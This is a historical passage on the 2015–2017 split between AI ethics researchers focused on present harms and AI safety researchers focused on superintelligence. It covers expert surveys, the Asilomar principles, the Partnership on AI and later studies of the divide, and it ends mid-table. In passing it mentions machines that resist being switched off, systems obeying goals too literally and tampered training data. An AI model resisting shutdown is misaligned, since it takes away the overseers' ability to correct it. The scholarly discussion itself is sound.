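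The grant's later defenders reply that OpenAI already existed and would probably have found the money elsewhere, perhaps by turning to investors sooner. They add that a board member's influence is hard to demonstrate even when it is real. Both points are fair, but the first also implies that the money achieved little, so the case for the grant depends entirely on the board seat. Open Philanthropy planned a thorough review after three years to assess whether its involvement was making OpenAI a positive influence on safety, but it does not appear to have published one.

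The evidence of Karnofsky's influence in the first few months is mixed. The June 2017 paper on learning from human preferences was the kind of research he wanted to encourage, but Christiano and Amodei must have begun it before he could have had much effect. A month later, Sutskever left safety research out of his list of OpenAI's needs.

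## The dispute over near-term and long-term risks, 2015 to 2017

While Open Philanthropy was making its first large grants, many AI researchers and social scientists thought that long-term risk already received too much attention. They argued, often all at once, that very capable machines were far away, that nobody could do useful work on them yet, and that worrying about them diverted money and attention from people whom existing systems were already harming. Each of these claims can be true without the others. Russell, for example, expected superintelligence to take more than 25 years and still set up a research centre to work on controlling it. Someone who expected it within ten years could still think that a defendant facing a biased computer program needed help first.

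### How far away was it?

Andrew Ng, a member of the 2009 AAAI panel, had become chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In a February 2015 interview with Splinter, *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. People might one day die of pollution on a crowded Mars, but it was "just not productive to work on that right now". Fortune (2016) reported that he didn't object to committees on the subject but didn't want to sit on one.

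Ng's comparison combines a claim about timing with a claim about usefulness. His evidence on timing came from machine translation. Programs had processed nearly every text available in both English and Chinese, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, but still translated much worse than people who had read far less. He concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, and that evil machines were perhaps hundreds or thousands of years away.

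This was good evidence that the programs of 2015 learned inefficiently, but it was little help in predicting the date, because nobody knew how long it would take to find better algorithms. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*, an answer on the website Quora, Ng admitted that everyone in the field hoped for a breakthrough but none of them could predict when it would come.

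Oren Etzioni, who had signed the open letter of 2015, surveyed other experts in March 2016. AAAI sent the anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers with long records of important work. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the single question, which quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows (41%) replied.

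| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September. He called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity.

Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked respondents about a threat. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey, and Etzioni had counted him among the unworried. Bostrom, too, thought the usual expert forecasts gave too little weight to late dates. Dafoe and Russell added that anyone who ignored dangers more than 25 years away would also have to ignore climate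 change.

Dafoe and Russell also defended an earlier survey, which Etzioni had criticised Bostrom for relying on. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) had sent a questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. One group was the 100 most cited AI researchers. Dafoe and Russell reported that more than half of those in this group who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. This result at least addressed the right question, though people who already took the subject seriously may have been more likely to fill in a questionnaire from Bostrom's institute.

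Etzioni's survey found that hardly any of the senior researchers who replied expected superintelligence before 2041, which was useful to know when newspapers gave the opposite impression. But those researchers may still have thought the chance was more than negligible. A fellow who saw a 40% chance of superintelligence within 25 years should still have answered "more than 25 years", because that was the likelier outcome. Karnofsky could have given the same answer while telling donors that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. In November Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and wrote that "time will tell" on the remaining disagreements.

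Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) asked for probabilities in a larger survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They invited all 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 of them (21%) replied in May and June 2016. The invitation did not mention the subject, so that people with strong views about it would not be more likely to respond. The team was not neutral, since Grace ran AI Impacts, Dafoe was a co-author, and FLI and Open Philanthropy supported the work.

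Taken together, the respondents gave a 10% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within nine years, and a 50% chance that they would within 45 years. But when Grace and colleagues asked some of them about every occupation, the estimate for a 50% chance rose to 122 years. The two questions mean nearly the same thing, since a machine that can do every task can do every job. Respondents who took their first degrees in Asia expected machines that could do every task in 30 years, and those who took them in North America expected them in 74.

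Answers that change this much with the wording are poor evidence for any particular date, whether centuries away, as Ng suggested, or decades away. Researchers repeated the survey in 2022 and in October 2023, when 2,778 people from six publication venues took part.

### Was it too early to start?

Tom Dietterich and Eric Horvitz were as sceptical as Ng of an intelligence explosion. They wrote in *Rise of Concerns About AI*, an October 2015 article in *Communications of the ACM*, that the idea conflicted with what computer scientists knew about computational complexity, the study of how much computing different problems require. Some problems become so much harder as they grow that even a vastly better machine makes little progress on them.

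Yet Dietterich and Horvitz wanted computer scientists to keep investigating how people might lose control of machines, even if the risk seemed "very small and far in the future". They also pointed out that a system with access to weapons or financial markets could be dangerous without being particularly intelligent.

They considered near-term risks more important, though, and listed five:

- errors in AI software, especially in programs that learn
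- attackers who tamper with the data from which a system learns
- systems that obey too literally, such as a car that drives at 125 mph because its passenger asked to reach the airport as quickly as possible
- confused handovers between people and machines, which had already contributed to air accidents when pilots took over from autopilots
- the effects of automation on jobs and the distribution of wealth

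Dietterich and Horvitz thought that many stories about runaway superintelligence were variations on the problem of a self-driving car that drives dangerously because it was told to hurry. In their view, research on that problem addressed both near-term and long-term risks. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" developed this argument in 2016.

The strongest argument for starting early was that the work would take a long time. In *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), a World Economic Forum essay, two advocates of long-term research wrote that they expected high-level machine intelligence later than most AI scientists did. They still wanted research to begin because they thought making such machines safe would take several decades of research and coordination, as managing climate change does. If the machines are 50 years away, people can wait ten years to begin preparation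 that takes 40 years, but they are already ten years late if it takes 60.

Ng could accept this arithmetic and still object that nobody knew what to do with the time. He told his interviewer that the danger was so far away that he didn't know how to work on it productively. The climate comparison is weak here because climate scientists can measure the gas that causes the problem, whereas safety researchers in 2015 had to guess what kind of machine they were preparing for.

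Etzioni doubted that AI was dangerous in the way people feared. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quotes him as saying that the popular fear "equates intelligence with autonomy". This resembles Karnofsky's 2012 argument that advanced AI might be only a tool. Dafoe and Russell answered that a badly specified objective could make a very capable machine dangerous even if it had no will of its own. Etzioni was right to distinguish intelligence from autonomy, but the distinction makes people safer only if companies choose not to build autonomous machines, and several were already trying to build them.

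Grace and colleagues also showed their respondents part of an argument by Russell about why highly advanced AI might be dangerous, and asked how important the problem was and how valuable it would be to work on it at that time.

| Question | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this an important problem? | Not real or not important: 30% | Moderately important: 31% | Important or among the most important: 39% |
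| How valuable is work on it now, compared with other problems in the field? | Less: 63% | As valuable: 28% | More: 8% |
| How hard is it, compared with other problems in the field? | Easier: 26% | As hard: 42% | Harder: 33% |
| How much should society prioritise AI safety research? | Less than now: 12% | About the same: 41% | More than now: 48% |

Of the respondents, 70% thought the problem at least moderately important, while 63% thought work on it less valuable than other work in machine learning. Many evidently agreed with Russell about the danger and with Ng about the timing of the research. Half also doubted the step on which Bostrom's argument most depends, rating the case for an intelligence explosion as unlikely or quite unlikely to be broadly correct. But the median respondent gave a 5% chance that machines better than people at everything would lead to an extremely bad outcome,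 such as human extinction.

Nearly half of respondents wanted society to give safety research a higher priority than it had, though most thought the problem a poor use of a researcher's time compared with other work in machine learning. These answers are compatible because a problem can matter less than the average problem in its field and still deserve more than the few dozen researchers working on it. The answers are also fairly casual opinions, since a third of respondents said they had thought little or very little about when such machines would arrive.

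### People already harmed

These surveys asked people who built AI systems and left out the people subject to them. Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher who studied the social effects of technology, thought this was part of the problem. In a June 2016 article for the New York Times, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, she argued that warnings from Musk and Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars and many conferences, and that "this hand-wringing is a distraction" from the discrimination that programmers were already building into software.

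Crawford's closing passage, which Boing Boing reprinted, became the best-known version of the complaint. She wrote that the loudest voices in the debate about superintelligence were affluent white men, for whom the biggest threat was perhaps "an artificially intelligent apex predator", but that "the threats are here" for people who already faced bias.

She was right about who took part. Only 5% of the respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey were women, about half the proportion among the researchers who didn't reply. An argument about superintelligence can be right even if a rich man makes it, but people tend to notice the dangers that could affect them, and few AI researchers were likely to be scored by a risk-assessment program in court.

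That October, Crawford and Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, made the case in more detail in Nature. In "There is a blind spot in AI research" (Crawford and Calo, 2016), they argued that hospitals, courts and employers already used AI, but that there was no agreed method for assessing its lasting effects on people. They quoted the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who had written that the real problem with computers was that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world".

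Those who focused on near-term risks had evidence of harm. In a 2013 study, Google searches for first names common among black people were 25% more likely to bring up advertisements for criminal-records checks than searches for names associated with white people. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported on software that judges used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. The software mistakenly flagged black defendants as likely reoffenders at almost twice the rate of white defendants.

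One of their examples did not involve prejudice. Researchers had trained a program to predict which patients with pneumonia would develop complications, so that doctors could send the others home. It worked well except that it recommended sending home patients with asthma, who are at high risk. The hospital automatically put asthmatic patients into intensive care, so its records rarely listed them as having needed further care, and the program learned to classify them as low risk. Better mathematics alone would not have revealed the mistake, because finding it required knowing how the hospital worked.

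Crawford and Calo identified three usual responses to such problems. Companies followed the rules and fixed faults after a scandal, designers consulted likely users about their values, and commentators discussed thought experiments, such as the robot apocalypse and the choice of whom a driverless car should hit. They found all three responses valuable but insufficient. They proposed "social-systems analysis", in which researchers from law, sociology, anthropology and other fields would study a system's effects on everyone involved, from conception to regulation. The analysis might conclude that nobody should build the system.

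Alignment research deals with machines that don't do what their owners intend, but Crawford and Calo were just as worried about machines that do. In Chicago, for example, the police used an algorithm to list people likely to be involved in a shooting. A study found that the police became more likely to target the people listed, but that crime did not fall. Even a perfectly aligned version, which would do what the police intended, could still lead them to target people who had done nothing wrong.

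### Money, attention and the White House

Defenders of long-term safety work usually answered the charge that it took resources by saying, correctly, that it was a tiny share of what the world spent on AI. By AI Impacts' estimate, the whole long-term safety field spent about a hundredth as much in 2016 as Google had reportedly paid for DeepMind.

But the answer uses the wrong comparison, because nobody had accused safety researchers of taking money from Google. Crawford and Calo wanted governments, foundations and companies to fund research on AI's effects on society. The budget for that research was also small, so a few million dollars could matter to it. The charge is still weak as a complaint about money, because it assumes that the same donors would otherwise have funded research on bias. Musk gave to FLI because of a letter about making AI robust and beneficial. Open Philanthropy had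 looked at unemployment and inequality and expected other funders to deal with them. If it had not funded work on long-term AI risk, it would more likely have spent the money on another of its causes.

The answer also doesn't address public attention, where the critics had a better case. Attention is limited, since a newspaper may run only one story about AI in a week and a minister may read only one briefing. Crawford and Calo wrote that hypothetical situations had "dominated the public debate". Sven Koenig, writing to the White House for the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, complained that the media featured celebrities who were not experts and had made part of the public afraid. Ng wrote on Quora that fear of killer AI was already leading policymakers to "misallocate resources to address a phantom", and in 2017 he told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that people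 used the hype about evil AI to whitewash the loss of jobs.

None of them measured the coverage, and the total amount of attention to AI may not have been fixed. Musk and Hawking helped make AI front-page news, which may have made editors more willing to print stories about courtroom software. The effect on government is easier to check because the White House held public workshops on AI in 2016, some of which Crawford and Calo helped organise, and then published its conclusions.

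The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) came out on 12 October, the day before the essay in Nature. The council judged that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy", because the right policies for the near to medium term were almost exactly the same whether or not the fears were justified. It argued that the government should address existing security, privacy and safety risks, which was also the best way to prepare for more speculative ones, and invest in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

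This was sensible advice for 2016, when no government had much idea what else to do about superintelligence. It also depended on the covering letter's forecast that machines were "very unlikely" to match people's general intelligence within 20 years. Many people would call a 10% chance "very unlikely", so the White House and Karnofsky may have disagreed less about the odds than about how to respond to them. President Obama told Wired that later generations would be able to see general AI coming and work out what to do. That is reasonable if progress is gradual, but not if Bostrom was right that the last steps could be quick.

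The council gave bias much more space than superintelligence. It discussed the ProPublica investigation, predictive policing and hiring, and explained how a program can discriminate even if nobody meant it to. In an example from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, a website trains a program to detect false names, and the program learns that a first name nobody else uses is probably invented. Members of a small ethnic group with distinctive names will then lose their accounts more often because there are fewer of them. So superintelligence had not distracted the officials who wrote the policy. But when Mlot (2016) covered the document in the press the next day, the headline, *White House: We're researching AI, but don't worry about killer robots*, was about the danger the council had given the least weight.

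People on both sides welcomed the White House report. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) called it "very promising" because the government had acknowledged the discussion of AI risk and recommended research on long-term challenges. Etzioni wrote that it had eased some of his concern about misleading news coverage. Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin, who had published a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, was less pleased. He argued in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* that the government had asked for too little transparency because it underestimated how powerful AI would become. Transparency was also one of the critics' main demands, but Hibbard wanted more of it for long-term reasons.

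The two camps' labels were a poor guide to people's positions, as AAAI's submission to the White House shows. Writing for the association, Stephen Smith said that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence and that false fears should not hold back research. He also called for a new discipline of "AI Safety Engineering" and for funding to support it.

### The critics' own institutions

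*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) traces AI ethics to longer traditions of studying how algorithms affect society, and dates its growth as an organised field to the mid-2010s, the same period as AI safety. Research on algorithmic bias did not begin as a reply to Bostrom. The first workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning took place in December 2014, a few weeks before the Puerto Rico conference. The workshop became annual, and the first full conference on the subject followed at New York University in February 2018. That conference, now called FAccT, is one of the main venues for AI ethics research.

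The workshops sometimes covered topics that safety researchers were also studying. Crawford lists a paper on the ethics of letting AI systems experiment by themselves, which she wrote with four colleagues for the 2016 workshop. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had raised a version of the same question in June of that year.

AI Now began as one of the White House events, a symposium that Crawford and Meredith Whittaker of Google organised in New York on 7 July 2016. It covered the social and economic effects of AI "in the near term". The speakers included Jason Furman, the president's chief economic adviser, who said his biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it. Crawford and her colleagues published a report from the symposium, and in November 2017 she and Whittaker opened the AI Now Institute at New York University to study the effects of AI on rights, work, bias and public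 services.

Large donors followed in January 2017, when a group of them announced the $27 million Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund. Reid Hoffman and the Omidyar Network, the investment and grant-making organisation of eBay's founder, each committed $10 million. The Knight Foundation, which mainly supports journalism, committed $5 million, and the Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta added $1 million each. The money went first to two established institutions, the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society.

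The fund was about four times the size of FLI's first grant competition, and nearly as large as the $30 million that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI two months later. Its size is hard to reconcile with the idea that work on superintelligence had used up the available philanthropy. Hoffman, one of the fund's two largest donors, was also funding OpenAI.

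## Attempts at a common programme, from 2015 to the present

Hoffman could support both camps with two donations, but getting them to work together was harder. A university, a group of companies and FLI all tried between December 2015 and January 2017.

### A centre and a partnership

Cambridge made the first attempt in December 2015, when the Leverhulme Trust promised the university £10 million over ten years for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Huw Price, one of CSER's founders, became academic director. The executive director was Stephen Cave, a philosopher and former diplomat, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017). Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley were partners.

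The grant averaged £1 million a year, more than FHI's budget in 2014, though four universities shared it. The trust belonged to neither camp, and the centre's early projects included value alignment, transparency, autonomous weapons and the effects of AI on democracy. The grant required the centre to do research, but AI companies had no obligation to act on its findings.

On 28 September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced their own body, the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that they would fund. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who had co-chaired the AAAI panel, and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind led it at first. Apple joined in January 2017. Half the seats on the board then went to outsiders, including Dario Amodei of OpenAI, the economist Jason Furman and the head of the Massachusetts branch of the American Civil Liberties Union.

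Members endorsed eight tenets, which included protecting people's privacy, making AI reliable and opposing uses that violate human rights. The partnership planned to publish research and recommend good practice, and said it did not intend to lobby governments. It had no power to inspect a member's systems or fine a member that broke the tenets. It set up one working group on safety-critical AI and another on fairness, transparency and accountability, so the division between these two areas of research continued within the partnership.

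In October 2020 the digital-rights group Access Now resigned, saying it had not found that the partnership changed its member companies' attitudes. Membership required little of a company. This probably helped bring competitors together, but it gave outsiders few ways to hold them to the tenets.

### The Asilomar conference

FLI tried to get agreement on principles at a conference called "Beneficial AI", held from 5 to 8 January 2017 at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met in 2009. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists the sponsors as Musk, Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, Alexander Tamas and the Center for Brains, Minds, and Machines. The first three were already major funders of long-term safety research, and an AI programme at FHI named after Tamas employed several attendees.

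More than 150 people came, about twice as many as in Puerto Rico, including some of the best-known critics of the long-term view. Kate Crawford sat on a panel about law with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Kent Walker of Google. Her co-author Ryan Calo gave one of the opening talks, Andrew Ng discussed automation, and Oren Etzioni joined a panel on human-level AI. Friday afternoon's sessions covered economics, all of Saturday's main sessions covered human-level AI and superintelligence, and Sunday morning's sessions covered law, policy and ethics.

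The Future of Life Institute (FLI) began drafting the principles before the conference. According to its *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers read reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, compiled a long list of opinions about how to manage the technology, and looked for overlaps. They surveyed the participants in advance and revised the list substantially. At the conference, small groups discussed the principles, added several and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same one. In a final survey, FLI asked all the participants how far they supported each version, and it kept only those that at least 90% supported.

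Gizmodo reported that the discussions were often contentious. The 90% rule meant that if 150 people voted, any 16 could defeat a principle. Either camp could probably have found 16 votes, so a principle had to be acceptable to both. The adopted principles are therefore good evidence of what the participants had in common, but the rule also favoured wording that people could interpret in different ways.

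### The 23 principles

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) fall into three groups. The first five principles, on research, call for beneficial rather than "undirected" intelligence, and for funding to study how to make AI beneficial. They also call for exchanges with policymakers, a culture of trust among researchers, and cooperation between developers to avoid cutting corners on safety.

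Principles 6 to 18, on ethics and values, combine the concerns of both camps. They cover safety throughout a system's life, explanations when a system causes harm or takes part in a court's decision, and the moral responsibility of designers. Highly autonomous systems should have goals that align with human values, and all systems should respect dignity, rights and cultural diversity. Two principles deal with personal data and two with sharing the benefits of AI. The others are that people should choose whether to delegate decisions to machines, that those who control very advanced AI should not subvert society's civic processes, and that countries should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. This last principle was milder than the ban FLI had called for in 2015.

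The last five principles, on "longer-term issues", warn against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI and call for planning that matches the profound change it could bring. They also call for strict controls on self-improving or self-replicating systems, and say that superintelligence should benefit everyone. Principle 21 says that efforts to reduce risks, especially catastrophic or existential ones, must be "commensurate with their expected impact". People who put the chance of extinction at one in ten or one in a billion could both vote for this, although they would spend very different amounts.

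Principle 8, on judicial transparency, addresses a near-term problem. It says that an autonomous system involved in a judicial decision should provide "a satisfactory explanation auditable by a competent human authority". This seems to apply to the courtroom software that ProPublica had investigated eight months earlier. But the judge still made the decision, so the software's maker could argue that the system was not autonomous. The principle also requires an explanation only for an authority, not for the defendant. And the maker could truthfully explain that a score depended on previous arrests without making the scores any less biased. None of the 23 principles contains the word "bias" or "discrimination".

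Francesca Rossi of IBM noticed a similar gap in the principle on value alignment, which covers only highly autonomous systems. She thought alignment was just as important when a person works closely with a machine and makes the final decision.

Principle 23 allows people to develop superintelligence only if it serves ethical ideals that are "widely shared" and benefits everyone, not just a single country or company. It doesn't specify who decides which ideals are widely shared, or how anyone else could check a developer's motives. Altman, Musk and Ilya Sutskever all attended the conference. All three could have accepted the principle and still quarrelled, as they did that September, over who should control OpenAI. By 2025 FLI wanted much stricter conditions, and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could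 be done safely.

Researchers who agreed on a principle could also disagree about priorities. Dan Weld, who had received one of FLI's grants, agreed with the principle that researchers should not make strong assumptions about the limits of AI, but it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger, which he called "a distraction" from nearer problems such as job loss and terrorists' use of AI. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville replied, in effect, that AI safety researchers should plan for the worst case, as computer security experts do.

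### Who was missing, and who would enforce it

Anthony Aguirre of FLI told Gizmodo that the organisers hoped to involve "a very diverse set of stakeholders" while relying on the expertise of AI developers. They were more successful in drawing on developers' expertise than in bringing together a diverse group. Apart from Ng, every speaker at the main conference with an affiliation listed in the programme came from an organisation in North America or Europe. All nine members of the main panel on superintelligence were men. The ACLU and Human Rights Watch each had a speaker, but no trade union, legislature or regulator did. Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt, who had started the workshops on fairness in machine learning, are not on the list of attendees.

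A 90% vote could therefore show only that AI researchers, executives and their invited critics agreed. The participants had no mandate from the people whose data, jobs or court cases the principles concerned.

The principles also had no enforcement. FLI invited people to sign them but set up no body to hear complaints and no penalty for breaking them. SSEC's *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, by a critic at the University of Wisconsin, argued that without transparency about AI, the public would have "to trust technology elites" to follow the principles and interpret them reasonably. It noted that such trust had often been misplaced in the past, and that people disagree about what makes a society healthy, which Principle 17 takes for granted. The objection is strong, because a rule that developers must publish the purpose of their most advanced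 systems would at least have given outsiders something to check.

California's endorsement didn't change this. TechTarget's *Asilomar AI Principles* dates it to 2018, and a 2023 resolution on LegiScan recites the principles again. Such a resolution expresses the legislature's opinion but doesn't require companies to do anything. The principles were more useful for showing publicly that one list could include both privacy and superintelligence, though they still put "longer-term issues" under a separate heading.

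### Proposals to redraw the line

Several scholars argued against dividing researchers by whether they focused on near-term or long-term AI. Seth Baum, who studied catastrophic risks, made this case in "Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence" (2017). He called the two camps "presentists" and "futurists", and proposed that they see themselves as a single group of "societalists", who want AI to benefit society, in contrast to "intellectualists", who develop AI because it is interesting. On this view, researchers worried about biased software and those worried about superintelligence share the task of persuading other computer scientists to care about the consequences of their work.

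Baum recommended changing the profession's norms, doing technical research that would make any AI more beneficial, and supporting policies that covered all AI. He thought it would often be best to emphasise near-term AI, because researchers and policymakers were more interested in it. A futurist could accept that emphasis for norms, since a profession used to asking about consequences will probably keep asking about them. The case is less convincing for technical research, given MIRI's doubts about how much researchers can learn from weak systems.

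Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had moved from managing FHI to running CSER, argued in "Bridging Near- and Long-Term Concerns About AI" (2019) that the divide between the two sets of concerns was a mistake and that the connections between them deserved more attention. Early decisions about research and regulation can limit what is possible later, and people planning for advanced AI can learn from how institutions cope with existing systems. For example, a government that learns to audit courtroom software will have inspectors and legal powers that it could adapt for more capable systems. But even with such connections, a funder would still have to decide how to divide its money between near-term and long-term work.

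In "Beyond Near- and Long-Term" (2020), Carina Prunkl of Oxford and Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge argued that people used "near-term" and "long-term" inconsistently. They said the distinction combined four separate questions: whether research concerns existing AI or much more advanced AI, whether it concerns immediate effects or effects far in the future, whether those effects are well understood or speculative, and whether it gives priority to the most extreme effects or considers effects of every size.

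Face recognition shows why the questions are separate. If police use it to search for suspects, a researcher can study either the wrongful arrests it causes or the chance that a government could use it to stay in power permanently.

| Dimension | Wrongful arrests | Permanent dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Capability of the AI | Existing | Existing, perhaps with improvements |
| Time of the effects | Immediate | Might last for generations |
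| Certainty | Researchers can count cases | Speculative |
| Extremity | Serious for each person arrested | Extreme for a whole society |

The second problem is long-term on every dimension except capability. Researchers who work only on superintelligence might overlook it because the technology already exists, and those who work only on documented harms might do so because it hasn't happened yet. Prunkl and Whittlestone hoped that more precise descriptions would help researchers find neglected subjects like this one and chances to work together.

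Their scheme clarifies disagreements, such as those over how much weight to give speculative harms, but doesn't resolve them. The old labels will also remain convenient if people who study advanced AI usually care most about extreme and uncertain effects, as many of the field's founders did.

### Has the division closed?

In a study published in December 2025, Roytburg and Miller measured how often safety and ethics researchers worked together. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025 for 114 keywords typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics research, then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. About 45% contained only safety keywords, 46% only ethics keywords and 9.5% both.

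Roytburg and Miller then built a network of co-authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between members of the same group. They also looked at the shortest chains of co-authors connecting safety researchers with ethics researchers, and compared some results with networks in which they had randomly shuffled the authors' labels.

| Measure | Real network | Shuffled labels |
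|---|---|---|
| Shortest safety–ethics chains that pass through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| The same for the best-connected 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs connected within five links | 16.9% | 21.5% |

They concluded that the two fields were deeply insular and that contact between them depended on a few people. The second conclusion is only weakly supported, because a few people also account for most of the connections in the shuffled networks, as they will in any field where some authors write far more than others. The third row is better evidence of separation.

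But the labels produce some of the separation. Roytburg and Miller call an author "pure" safety or "pure" ethics if all their papers contain keywords from only one list. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author can't have written a paper together, because its keywords would make at least one of them "mixed", so every chain of co-authors between the two pure groups has to go through somebody else. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% were mixed. That is hard to reconcile with two closed communities, although one stray keyword could be enough to make an author mixed.

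Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that co-authorship also can't show whether researchers read, cite or influence one another. It doesn't show why two people haven't collaborated, either. They might be hostile to each other, or they might study different things. The study leaves out journals, preprints and companies' technical reports, where much safety research appears. It also begins in 2020, so it can't show whether the division is wider or narrower than it was in 2016.

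In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared what AI ethics and AI safety researchers study, rather than who works with whom. They took 1,770 ethics papers from that field's two main conferences, FAccT and AIES. Safety had no equivalent conference, so they took 1,780 papers from an earlier review and from the websites of 35 organisations and some individuals. One of the two researchers read every title and abstract, in random order, and assigned each paper up to three categories of risk and of remedy.

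They found seven kinds of risk that both safety and ethics researchers studied, including systems that nobody can explain, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, deliberate misuse, and data that differ from those a system was trained on. The last was one of the five topics in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Safety researchers mostly asked whether such data would make a system perform worse, and ethics researchers whether they would make it unfair to some groups. Ethics researchers generally wanted systems to be explainable so that people could hold someone accountable after a failure, and safety researchers so that engineers could prevent one.

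Large differences remained between ethics and safety research. Ethics researchers often involved the people affected by a system in their studies, but safety researchers almost never did. Hardly any safety papers dealt with reducing bias, and hardly any ethics papers dealt with machines that redesign themselves.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the wording of the two fields' abstracts became more similar over time, mainly because safety papers moved closer to ethics papers. This may show that safety researchers had become more interested in social effects, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may have made everybody's prose more alike. Their choice of organisations could also have affected the result.

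Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways the camps deal with each other: attacking, ignoring, coexisting without engaging, and "critical bridging", in which people work on shared problems and say openly where they disagree. Asilomar had some critical bridging, since Crawford and Altman sat on the same panel, but its separate list of longer-term issues looks more like coexistence. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend starting with shared problems because people can work on these without first agreeing about moral philosophy. They admit that this leaves out money, which may be a main cause of the conflict.

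The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI now holds an annual conference for both fields. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17, recruiting mainly from the 2026 conference. Although most of these researchers had chosen to attend a joint conference, the technical researchers among them collaborated across disciplines less than the others and valued research with human subjects less. Many of those surveyed also lacked the time, money and access to participants for such research, so the separation has partly practical causes.

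Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, instead put everything under one name, arguing that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. This definition equally covers research on biased courtroom software and research on machines that resist being switched off. They think many safety researchers would accept it if asked, but that in practice these researchers treat the field as mainly about catastrophes caused by future systems, or as a branch of engineering. How the field is defined influences which projects get funded and which experts governments consult.

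Harding and Kirk-Giannini judge a definition by whether it explains what existing safety research has in common and whether it helps to reduce harm. Their own definition does well on the first test. For example, the hospital program that sent asthma patients home fits the description of an accident given in "Concrete Problems". The second test is harder to apply. A broad definition would stop officials from ignoring bias just because it isn't called safety, but it could also let a company describe a filter for rude words as AI safety work and do nothing about more serious dangers.

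The definition also leaves out some of what AI ethics researchers do. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that questions about power and legitimacy are often not about reducing harm. Research on whether the Chicago police's list led officers to target innocent people would count as AI safety, but the definition leaves out the separate question of whether the police should have the authority to make such a list at all.

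## Where the money and the institutions went, 2017 to 2026

In a February 2017 tally for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), Sebastian Farquhar put the field's spending at $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, roughly doubling each year. He forecast $10.5 million for 2017.

Farquhar counted organisations that were explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligence. If an organisation also did other work, he estimated the relevant share from its list of projects. He left out near-term AI policy and mainstream computer science on verification and control, which might have been just as useful but was hard to assess. In practice the boundary was loose. His list includes FLI grants on quite different subjects, such as AI threats to the financial system. It also includes $800,000 of FHI's 2014 budget of about $1.2 million, although only two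 of FHI's researchers were then free to choose what they worked on.

He tried to count money when people spent it, not when a funder awarded it. For FLI's grants, he assumed that recipients spent nothing in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. Company spending was harder to estimate, so he asked researchers inside and outside the companies how much time people spent on safety, and allowed $300,000 a year for each full-time researcher, including overheads and computing. He estimated that in 2016 DeepMind spent $1 million, OpenAI $450,000 and Google Brain $150,000, the allowance for half a full-time researcher. Adding or removing one full-time researcher would have changed the companies' total by almost a fifth.

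| Spending, $ million | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research at universities | 0 | 0 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
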